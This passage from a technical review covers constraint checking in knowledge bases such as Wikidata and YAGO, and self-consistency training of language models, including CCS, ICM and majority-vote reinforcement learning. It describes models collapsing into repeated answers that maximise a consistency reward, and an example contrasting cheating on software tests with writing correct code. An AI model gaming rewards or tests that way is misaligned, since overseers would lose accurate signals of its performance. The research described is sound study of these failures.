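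### How many facts break the rules

Violations of Wikidata's mandatory and normal type constraints were rare at the end of 2020. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) checked about 513 million statements against these constraints, which require the subject of a statement to belong to a listed class. It excluded properties that only hold identifiers from other databases. The violation rate was 0.08% for mandatory constraints, 0.76% for normal ones and 20% for suggestions.

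They also collected 76.5 million statements that editors had permanently removed since 2014, which can be used to test whether violations indicate bad data. For normal type constraints, their counts imply that editors had removed about 60% of the statements that broke the rule and only 6% of those that satisfied it, so a violation was a useful warning. But 85% of the removed statements had satisfied their type constraint. Some of these were not errors, since editors also remove statements when they merge duplicate entries, but many mistakes probably broke no type rule.

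Violations of 13 kinds of Wikidata constraint then rose from about 21 million in 2019 to about 193 million in 2023. These totals come from adding up the figures in *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* (Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025), which compared copies of Wikidata from the two years. About 14 million of the 2019 violations, or 65%, had disappeared by 2023.

The table shows six of the 13. The third and fourth columns cover the violations from 2019 that had disappeared by 2023. One violation can have several repairs, so the shares for different kinds of repair can total more than 100%.

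| Constraint | Violations, 2019 → 2023 | Gone by 2023 | Most common repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject must have a listed type | 3.1 million → 34.3 million | 84% | Replace a setting in the constraint (63%) |
| Value must have a listed type | 0.64 million → 27.6 million | 81% | Add the missing type to the data (52%) |
| Only one value allowed | 2.8 million → 95 million | 24% | Delete the constraint (73%) |
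| Another statement required | 5.4 million → 16.7 million | 69% | Add the missing statement (61%) |
| Conflicts with another statement | 0.18 million → 1.8 million | 67% | Drop the forbidden item from the constraint (80%) |
| Relation must hold both ways | 3.7 million → 0.25 million | Nearly all | Remove the statement (95%) |

Wikidata had more facts in 2023, and its editors had written many more rules, so this increase does not mean that Wikidata became nine times less accurate. Ferranti and colleagues found that most new violations came from newly created constraints. For example, a new rule requiring links to official websites and similar pages to state the page's language produced more than 1.8 million violations, although no existing link had become less accurate.

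In *WiCleanData*, Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026) reported about 6 million type violations but didn't explain how they counted them, so the lower figure may not reflect a real decrease since 2023. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, Zhao and Takeda (2025) confirmed that classification errors and over-general links between classes persist in the domains they examined.

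### When the rule is at fault

For several kinds of constraint, editors removed violations mainly by changing the constraint itself. Ferranti and colleagues found that only 4% of repairs to subject-type violations deleted the offending statement, and 12% added a missing type. Far more changed the constraint, and 35% added a link to the class hierarchy, such as a statement that one class is a kind of another.

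The property "towards" is one such case. Its constraint allowed only transport stops as subjects, and Shenoy and colleagues found that all 64 statements using the property broke it. In 28 of them the subject was a vein, because editors had begun to use "towards" for the direction of blood flow. This could be semantic drift, since the property had moved beyond its original meaning, or a sensible extension that left the constraint out of date. The violations showed that usage had changed, but not which description was right.

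A changed rule does not prove that the old one was wrong. Wikidata editors removed the requirement to give a point in time for each position a person has held, and about 375,000 violations disappeared. They may have decided that the requirement was a mistake, or that nobody would ever fill in so many dates. Comparing two copies of Wikidata can't show the order of the edits or the reasons for them.

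Rule changes can create violations as well. Wikidata requires film cast members to have a suitable occupation. Between 2019 and 2023, editors added 14 occupations to the permitted list and removed two. Ferranti and colleagues link these changes to 396,000 repairs, but also count 863,000 new violations of the same rule.

Even when the data are at fault, the violation does not determine the repair. If Wikidata lists A as B's spouse but not B as A's, either a statement is missing or the existing one is false, and Shenoy and colleagues point out that software can't infer which. For relations that must hold both ways, like this one, 95% of editors' repairs removed the one-sided statement and 4% added the missing one. For pairs of inverse relations, such as parent and child, 81% added the missing statement. A program that always added the missing statement would have matched most of the editors'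 repairs to inverse relations but few of their repairs to relations that must hold both ways.

### Ten million exclusion violations

Wikidata handles mutual exclusion separately, through statements that divide a class into non-overlapping classes. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, found 7,027 pairs of classes that editors had declared disjoint in this way. Each declaration also applies to everything below the two classes, so a few cover very many classes. The rule that nothing is both an abstract entity and a concrete object separates about 1.3 million classes from 2.8 million others.

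They counted about 10 million violations in August 2024, nearly all of them individual items that belonged to two disjoint classes. They traced these violations to 14,480 "culprits", the most general classes that fell under both sides of a disjoint pair. If "bow" counts as both a gun and a draft weapon, for example, all 26 kinds of bow inherit the conflict, and correcting "bow" will probably correct them too.

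Of these, 10,656 arose because editors had used "gene" both for a sequence of bases, which is abstract information, and for the physical molecule. The class "gene" was listed only as abstract, so it broke no rule itself, but thousands of its subclasses were also listed as physical objects, so the conflicts appeared one level below the mistake. Doğan and Patel-Schneider conclude that removing the link between "gene" and the abstract classes would resolve all 10,656, leaving at most 3,728 separate mistakes in total.

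A false link in Wikidata spreads through inheritance, and deleting it removes its consequences at once. In NELL, by contrast, the modules could keep supporting a mistake after it was deleted.

Some of the exclusion rules were also wrong. Editors had divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, which left no place for a seaplane. In another case, a rule separating natural from artificial objects conflicted with "artificial lake", because Wikidata listed every lake as natural. Doğan and Patel-Schneider recommend checking whether the rule makes sense before changing the data.

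A constraint had revealed one large conflict in Wikidata, over whether a biological sequence is a physical structure or data. To resolve it, they consulted a source outside Wikidata, an ontology on BioPortal, which is a collection of biomedical vocabularies. The ontology treated sequences as data, so they kept the abstract classification and cited BioPortal as the reference.

Other conflicts are harder to resolve because both sides are unreliable. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024) examines the rule that certain classes may contain only individual things, not other classes. The lists of such classes and the records of what they contain both had many errors, so neither could be used to correct the other. Many of the sets of problems were also too large for a small team to fix by hand.

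Wikidata shows people exclusion violations as they edit only if they install a plugin. Doğan and Patel-Schneider suggest making these warnings a standard feature, which could stop some mistakes before thousands of other entries inherit them.

The people who can make these repairs usually know one subject. Ferranti, Guiamarães and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can Fix This?*, grouped about 13,700 past repairs by topic and found that roughly 70% of the users who made them had worked in only one group. They also built a program that suggests who should handle a new violation. About 60% of the time, its top three suggestions included the person who had made the repair.

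### What YAGO leaves out

YAGO's team applies its constraints while building the knowledge base and leaves out anything that violates them. *YAGO 4.5* (Suchanek, Alam and colleagues, 2023) describes a small, hand-made hierarchy placed on top of selected Wikidata classes. The top-level classes, such as person, event and place, are mutually exclusive, except that a place can also be an organization and a creative work can also be a product. Fictional entities can belong to any class, so a fictional person still counts as a person.

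Central control makes this possible. Suchanek and colleagues quote a discussion among Wikidata contributors, which concluded that Wikidata's messy upper hierarchy was "not fully solvable without some dictator to decide and enforce it". YAGO's small team can decide such questions itself.

YAGO 4.5 has 132 million facts, compared with about 1.4 billion in Wikidata at the time. The team also leaves out specialised areas and classes that it considers uninformative, so this gap is not an error rate. The previous version, YAGO 4, had dropped nearly all of Wikidata's class hierarchy, and users complained that the remaining classes were too sparse. According to YAGO's website, version 4.6 has 167 million facts and comes with separate files of the excluded Wikidata statements, so anyone can check whether the filter removed true facts.

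In *YAGO 4: A Reason-able Knowledge Base*, Pellissier-Tanon et al. (2020) report that a manual evaluation found 95% of the original YAGO correct. They credit tight control over extraction, relations, types and constraints. They give the same accuracy for YAGO 3, which had 150 million facts. At that rate, about 7.5 million of those facts were false despite the cleaning.

These figures are far better than the 57% precision of NELL's new beliefs late in its first audit, but enforcement is only one possible reason. Another is that YAGO's early versions drew on Wikipedia, where people had already organised and checked much of the information, while NELL read ordinary web pages, including casino spam.

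*Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of knowledge bases, reports that the facts in YAGO 4 are provably consistent with its constraints. This consistency makes automated reasoning possible, but a false birthplace satisfies the constraints as well as a true one if both are cities.

### Repairing the rules before enforcing them

Peng and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by cleaning up Wikidata's rules and then enforcing them. For each link that makes class A a kind of class B, three language models answered whether A is a kind of B and whether B is a kind of A, and the majority decided. If the answers were yes and then no, the program kept the link. Two yeses meant that the classes were equivalent, two noes meant that the link was irrelevant, and no followed by yes meant that the link pointed the wrong way.

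The program then simplified the type constraints. One of them allowed only people and animal actors, so it had rejected the statement that Max, an animal, had *The Mask* as a notable work. The program replaced those classes with a broader one, "individual animal", which includes Max.

After these repairs, Peng and colleagues dropped every fact that still broke a type constraint, 7% of about 450 million, so the remaining collection has no type violations. They tested this collection on tasks such as classification and comparing documents, where it mostly did about as well as Wikidata or better. These tests don't measure how many of the roughly 30 million dropped facts were true.

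The models also judged each link separately, which can miss errors that build up along a chain. Peng and colleagues note that a book is correctly classed as a communications medium, but following the links up from that class leads to "state", and a book is arguably not a state.

### A system that labelled its own images

The Never-Ending Image Learner (NEIL) is closer to NELL because it learned from its own labels. Chen, Shrivastava and Gupta (2013) built it at Carnegie Mellon University to collect visual knowledge from the web around the clock. It labelled images and simultaneously discovered relationships between categories, such as that a Corolla is a kind of car and that a wheel is part of a car.

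Such relationships can act as soft constraints. If wheels are parts of cars, a car in a picture is evidence that a round object on it is a wheel. But NEIL found the relationships itself, so they have the same weakness as NELL's if-then rules.

By 10 October 2013, NEIL had run for two and a half months on a cluster of 200 processor cores. It had 1,152 categories of objects, 1,034 of scenes and 87 attributes, and Chen and colleagues report that it had found more than 1,700 relationships and labelled more than 400,000 visual instances. Soon afterwards, Carnegie Mellon University put the number of associations at 2,500. In a follow-up paper, *Enriching Visual Knowledge Bases via Object Discovery and Segmentation*, Chen, Shrivastava and Gupta (2014) report that NEIL had also outlined about 500,000 objects by 14 April 2014, less than nine months after it started.

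These numbers measure how much NEIL produced, not whether its categories kept their meaning. Even if the system were accurate at nine months, that would be weak evidence about drift over years.

### Flagging, enforcement and self-repair

Flagging preserves true facts that break a bad rule, along with the evidence against the rule. Because Wikidata saved the statements about veins, Shenoy and colleagues could see that every use of "towards" broke its constraint. A filter that rejected each of those statements on arrival would have hidden the problem, unless someone stored the rejected statements, as YAGO's team now does.

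A continually learning system that flags errors but keeps them among its beliefs would train on them. It could instead store flagged facts separately, exclude them from training, and let people look for rules that reject suspiciously many facts. NELL did part of this by storing candidate facts that it had not promoted.

Self-repair is riskier when the constraints are incomplete. Wikidata's editors can change a fact, a constraint or the class hierarchy, and for subject-type violations they mostly changed the constraint or the hierarchy. NELL could withdraw its own beliefs but not rewrite the constraints its designers had declared. With constraints as incomplete as Wikidata's, a system like NELL would often resolve a conflict by giving up a true belief. NELL's constraints came from a small team and may have been more reliable, despite lapses such as the broad "item" category.

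Outside repair is limited by its speed. While 14 million of Wikidata's violations from 2019 disappeared, about 185 million new ones appeared. Wikidata can tolerate this backlog because it does not learn from a violation that goes unrepaired for four years, whereas NELL went through hundreds of rounds of learning in the same length of time.

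## Language models trained on their own consistency

Like NELL, language models can learn from their own output. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on labels or ratings from people. Since 2022, researchers have tried to replace those labels with consistency among the model's own answers. Most of the experiments below lack the seed examples that NELL had, so they rely on consistency to identify the right concept as well as to keep it from drifting.

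### A probe for truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for signs of truth in language models' activations, the numbers that their internal layers compute. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each. To remove the effect of the answer word itself, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A small classifier called a probe then turns each text's activations into a probability that the text is true.

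If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to every text would make this term zero, so the right-hand term penalises a lack of confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25; 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05; and 1 and 0 give zero.

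Across five models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tested the effect of placing a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower CCS's accuracy. The loss does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate. Classifiers judged only by their agreement have the same ambiguity.

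CCS was based on the idea that few features other than truth would satisfy its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. For example, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with an even number of words, and the reverse to the rest, has a loss of zero. They also proved that, for a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be changed to produce any other classification at the same loss, by replacing each probability p with 1 − p on the questions where the two classifications differ.

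These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it would. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probe was supposed to learn whether a review was positive, but its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe learned Alice's opinion.

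Both results are reasoning shortcuts, and they suggest that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. As further evidence, Farquhar and colleagues point out that a standard statistical method with no consistency term, which finds only the direction in which the paired activations differ most, is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. The consistency rule may therefore have contributed little to the original result.

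### Labels that predict each other

One negation rule is a weak constraint. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a much stronger requirement, that each label should be predictable from all the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the mutual predictability. To compute it, the program shows the model all the labelled examples except one, records the log probability the model gives the missing label, and sums these values over all examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both labelled "true". The weight α was usually between 20 and 50.

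Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of opposing statements. In the first pair, one statement is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. Each pair must have one true and one false statement, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. Mutual predictability favours the two in which honesty and correct code are either both more harmless or both less harmless. Of these, the model gives a higher probability to the one in which both are more harmless. This final choice depends on what the model learned about harmlessness from human text.

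Checking every labelling of thousands of examples is impossible, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
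4. It accepts the result if the score U has risen. If U has fallen, it accepts the result with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a "temperature" that falls over time.

Accepting some worse results early helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 1% chance after 2,560 steps. The search can also revisit examples it has already labelled, which the first version of NELL could not do. When Wen and colleagues started the search with only wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately.

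They then fine-tuned models on the labels. The table gives the percentage of test examples that models in the Llama 3 family answered correctly.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
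| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |

The reference labels for Alpaca came from one person per example, while the test used the majority label from four people, so ICM outperformed ordinary human labelling there, not perfect labelling. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then used those labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A separate scoring model rated this assistant about equal on average to one trained with human labels, but better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

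Removing the logical rules lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, but on Alpaca the search then nearly always ended with the same label for every example, since identical labels predict each other perfectly. Wen and colleagues attribute their results mainly to mutual predictability. The logical rules mostly kept the search from giving every example the same label.

They also built a task in which the right answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but the instructions were only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. Preferring poems that mention the sun is as consistent as any other preference, but the model hasn't learned to associate the sun with good poems. ICM therefore finds a concept the model already has, and a designer who intends an unusual concept will get the ordinary one instead. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states a similar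 condition mathematically: such methods succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that produces the data.

### Replications and harder tests

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, a 2026 replication by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. It measured how much of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels each method closed. Fine-tuning that began from examples with random labels closed 62% to 96% of the gap. Such examples show the model what kind of task it faces, even though their labels carry no information. Feeding the model's predictions back to it as examples, and removing contradictions after each round, closed 91% to 99%. A high score on these data sets is therefore weak evidence for any particular method, because they are easy to do well on without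 labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule required answers with the same correct label to have the same predicted label. For a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital, the data included the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four were false, so the rule required the model to label all of them true or all of them false. If the model labeled Rome correctly, it had to label the other three correctly too. The rule therefore gave the model information from the human labels it was supposed to replace.

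Their attempts to rerun ICM itself, with the original code and settings, gave unstable results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples. Someone with correct labels could have stopped it at the peak, but the method is meant for cases where nobody has them.

Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved training on correct labels by roughly ten percentage points, but the simpler unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing. Some fell to 50–55%, close to chance, within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented this collapse. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM on the larger sets.

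All these tests used data in which truth was the most prominent feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used data in which it was not. One data set contained political statements that differed in accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the labels from almost every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. On maths problems, adding a note that someone agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points.

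In another test, the methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe, as real data usually would be. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. No method that relied on the unlabelled data scored above 0.75. The best score was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. It reached that score only with the larger of two models.

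Canavan and colleagues used the simpler feedback method instead of ICM, which they considered too expensive. Their results are still relevant to ICM, because mutual predictability rewards any concept that the model can apply reliably, including political leaning. They warn that such a failure may go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they can't check the answers. This risk matters especially for *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which applies ICM to moral judgments because uncontested labels are hard to obtain.

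### Rewarding the majority answer

ICM labels a data set and then trains on it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn high rewards. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used agreement among the model's own answers as the reward. For each question, it sampled 64 answers and took the most common one as the label. Answers that matched the label received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The labels change as the model changes during training.

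Short training runs gave large gains on math. The program trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers, for 10 to 80 episodes depending on the size of the set. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. On graduate-level science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Gains were smaller where the model had less relevant knowledge. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

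The trained models did better than a majority vote of the original model, which is surprising if the vote was their only training signal. Zuo and colleagues partly attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. Suppose that, out of 64 answers, ten give the same wrong number, six are correct and the other 48 are scattered over different wrong numbers. The wrong number wins the vote, but the 48 scattered answers still correctly earn 0, so 75% of the rewards are right.

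When the vote is wrong, the only answers that receive the correct reward are wrong answers that differ from the vote. This protection disappears as the model becomes more consistent. If 60 of the 64 answers later give the same wrong number and none is correct, only 6% of the rewards are right.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives another reason why wrong votes can do little harm. A model learns from many questions at once, and all of them change the same parameters. In the paper's measurements, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The harm depends on whether the errors on different questions push the parameters in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, their combined effect over N questions grows only in proportion to √N, while the useful signal, which the questions share, grows in proportion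 to N.

On five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct labels, within the margin of error. Wilson and colleagues also tested corrupted versions of the correct labels. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random left the update's direction unchanged but shrank it to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 of its original size. Flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed the direction. As in co-training, how the errors are related matters more than how many there are. Training on correct labels still gave better results than training on votes, and Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail on widely held misconceptions, or when training returns to the same questions until errors accumulate.

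### When training goes on

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran nearly the same method for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult maths problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 answers to each. Accuracy on separate test problems at first rose as fast as it did with correct labels. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, or 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had seen the whole set once. It then fell sharply, while a model trained on correct labels kept improving. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, accuracy collapsed after more than two passes.

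As accuracy fell, the reward jumped towards its maximum. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This maximizes the reward because the answers to each question always agree. Wilson and colleagues identify this kind of error as harmful, since it pushes the parameters in the same direction on every question.

Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not cause this collapse. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem, and once all its answers to a problem agree, there is nothing left to reward or penalise. Shafayat and colleagues think that a steady supply of new questions pushes a model towards giving the same answer to every question. If so, the danger is greatest for a continually learning system, which keeps receiving new material.

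A model can also become consistently wrong without giving the same answer to every question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model trained on AIME 2025, where the majority answer was almost never right. The share of answers that agreed with the majority rose towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. Sampling more answers per question makes the vote less noisy, but it can't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

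The usual way of scaling rewards makes a wrong majority hard to reverse. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the average reward for a question and divides by the standard deviation. If a share v of the answers match the majority, each matching answer gets a scaled reward of √((1 − v)/v) and each dissenting answer gets −√(v/(1 − v)). At v = 0.5 these are 1 and −1. At v = 0.9 they are 0.33 and −3, so a rare correct answer is penalised nine times as strongly as a wrong majority answer is rewarded. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this imbalance as one reason majority voting treats agreement as correctness.

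In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied when a model becomes locked into one answer to a multiple-choice question. They counted a question as decided once one option had a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions switched to another option.

The winner depends partly on luck. In the simplest version of their theory, where each option has its own parameter, the option that starts in second place wins with probability

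P(Y > g / (σ√η)),

where Y is a standard normal variable, g is the initial gap between the two leading options (measured in log odds), η is the size of each training step and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. If the gap is half of σ√η, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. Real networks share parameters between options, which shifts these odds, and Hwang and colleagues adjust for that. Their forecasts, made before training, predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. But neither the vote nor the forecast shows whether the winning answer is right.

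### Remedies for collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to stop training near the peak by tracking accuracy on a small labelled sample of about 170 problems, or 1% of DAPO. Another was to use fixed majority votes from the original model throughout, which made training stable and gave similar accuracy. Finally, training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse for at least three passes, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the answers agreed.

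These remedies limit how much the model learns from its own changing output. That is reasonable for a single training run, but a system meant to learn for years can't rely on the votes of its first version, which had learned the least, or keep training on only the easiest material. Early stopping also needs human labels, and new subject matter would need new labels.

Other remedies make the votes less dependent on one another. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer a rephrased version of each question and uses the majority answer to that version as the label for the original, and vice versa. An answer that depends on a particular wording then loses its reward. This resembles multi-view agreement, but the same model answers both versions, so a misconception it holds under any wording survives. A variant takes the labels from a separate teacher model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) keeps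 the majority vote but tries to stop the model from simply learning to repeat a popular answer. It blocks the training signal on the final answer, so that the reward changes only the reasoning before it.

Several groups have compared improved voting with the original method. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives confident answers more weight and takes separate votes within subgroups of answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers before the vote. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to detect when only a minority of answers are still correct, and to intervene before none are. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

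| Remedy | Model | Test | Majority vote | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence weights and subgroups | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 22.5 |
| Confidence weights and subgroups | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| Tool checks | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| Protection of minority answers | Qwen3-4B | Average of four maths tests | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The gains are modest, since five percentage points on 30 problems is one or two more correct answers. A better score at the end of a run also doesn't show whether the remedy would prevent a collapse in a longer run or only postpone it.

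Unlike the other two remedies, the tool checks bring in evidence from outside the model. Their relative benefit over plain voting grew from 0.2% on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 4.3% on the hardest, where votes are least reliable. *JURY-RL* goes further by requiring a formal proof to confirm the majority answer before it earns the normal reward. This removes the circularity in mathematics, but few of the categories that a system like NELL learns can be checked by anything like a proof.

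When no tool can check the answer, people can still supply some labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that correct labels for well-chosen questions substantially reduced collapse on maths and logic puzzles. However, every selection method in this comparison chose only from questions where the vote was already known to be wrong. A real project would have to find those questions first, and agreement among the model's answers is a poor guide to them once the model has become consistently wrong.

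### Consistency as a test

Developers can also use consistency to test a model without rewarding it. This suits forecasting, because they can check immediately whether several forecasts fit together, even though they can't check any forecast's accuracy until the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out several such checks. In the table, F is the probability the forecaster gives.

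| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q |
| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |

Earlier work by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used monotonicity checks, which require a series of answers to move in one direction. For example, the probability that someone will break a record by 2030 can't be lower than the probability that it will happen by 2028.

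Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a law will pass and, asked separately, a 45% chance that it will not. The sum is 1.15, so the violation v is 0.15, and at least one of the forecasts must be changed. The size of the violation also sets a minimum on the error. A common measure is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For the two forecasts together,

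total squared error = v²/2 + 2(m − o)²,

where o is the outcome and m is the average of the two probabilities that the answers imply for the law passing, here (0.70 + 0.55)/2 = 0.625.

The term v²/2 is 0.011. The total error is 0.29 if the law passes and 0.79 if it fails, so the inconsistency accounts for about 4% of the error in the first case and 1% in the second. A developer could remove the inconsistency by replacing the answers with 62.5% and 37.5%, but nearly all the error would remain, because the remaining error comes from not knowing whether the law will pass.

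Passing the checks proves very little, because a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes all four checks in the table, and so does one that is confidently wrong in a coherent way. In practice, violations may still show which forecasters are careless, if the same weaknesses cause both inconsistency and inaccuracy. But training can break this correlation, as it did for majority votes, where agreement was a fair sign of correctness until the model was rewarded for it. Developers who want to use inconsistency as a warning sign should therefore keep at least some of the checks out of training.

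## Constraint checks on the memory of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model carries out a task in several steps, for example by running code, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Many agents learn from one task to the next without changes to the model's weights. They write notes to a store outside the model, and software copies some of them into the prompt for a later task. Since the notes come from the agent's own work, the memory can drift for the same reason NELL's knowledge base did.

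The software usually writes to memory at the end of a task. It saves a record of what the agent did and how it turned out, or has the model condense that record into a general rule. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves the stored entries most similar to it, often one to five. It may later merge, overwrite or delete entries.

Suppose an agent in a simulated household searches every drawer before it finds the microwave, and then notes the rule "search the drawers before heating food". On later tasks it retrieves the rule, searches the drawers and still usually succeeds. The records of those tasks show successful runs that began with a search, so the model may derive the same rule from them again, even after the original rule is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this process error reproduction.

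### A constraint solver for a model's answers

An early design applied logical constraints directly to a model's stored answers. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, asked a fixed model true-or-false questions about 85 animals and plants. They stored each answer as a belief, with a weight based on the model's confidence. They also had 2,612 weighted rules, such as "a dog has a tail" and "nothing is both a dog and a bird". After each batch of questions, a solver went through all the beliefs so far and chose the set of true and false labels with the lowest cost:

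cost = λ × (weights of the answers it reverses) + (weights of the rules still broken).

The number λ sets how much the model's own answers count. In one real case, the model answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. To illustrate how the solver handles this, we can set λ = 1 and use invented weights of 0.7 for "plant", 0.8 for "vertebrate" and 0.9 for "tree". The rule that every tree is a plant has a weight of 0.8, and the rule that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate has a weight of 1.

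| Answers reversed | Rules still broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate | None | 0.8 |
| None | Plant and vertebrate exclude each other | 1.0 |
| Plant | Every tree is a plant | 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 |
| Plant and tree | None | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 |

The other four combinations have penalties of at least 1.7, so the solver correctly rejects "vertebrate", even though the model was more confident of it than of "plant". Without the belief about trees, the penalty for reversing "plant" would have been only 0.7, and the solver would have rejected that true belief instead. The neighbouring beliefs therefore determine which of two conflicting beliefs the solver keeps.

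BeliefBank also feeds stored beliefs back to the model. Before each new question, it adds three beliefs about the animal or plant in question to the prompt, preferably those that a wrong answer would contradict most strongly. For example, the model answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

The table shows the results after all the questions. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the beliefs satisfy.

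| Method | F1 (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback of random beliefs on the same subject | 77.8 | 72.3 |
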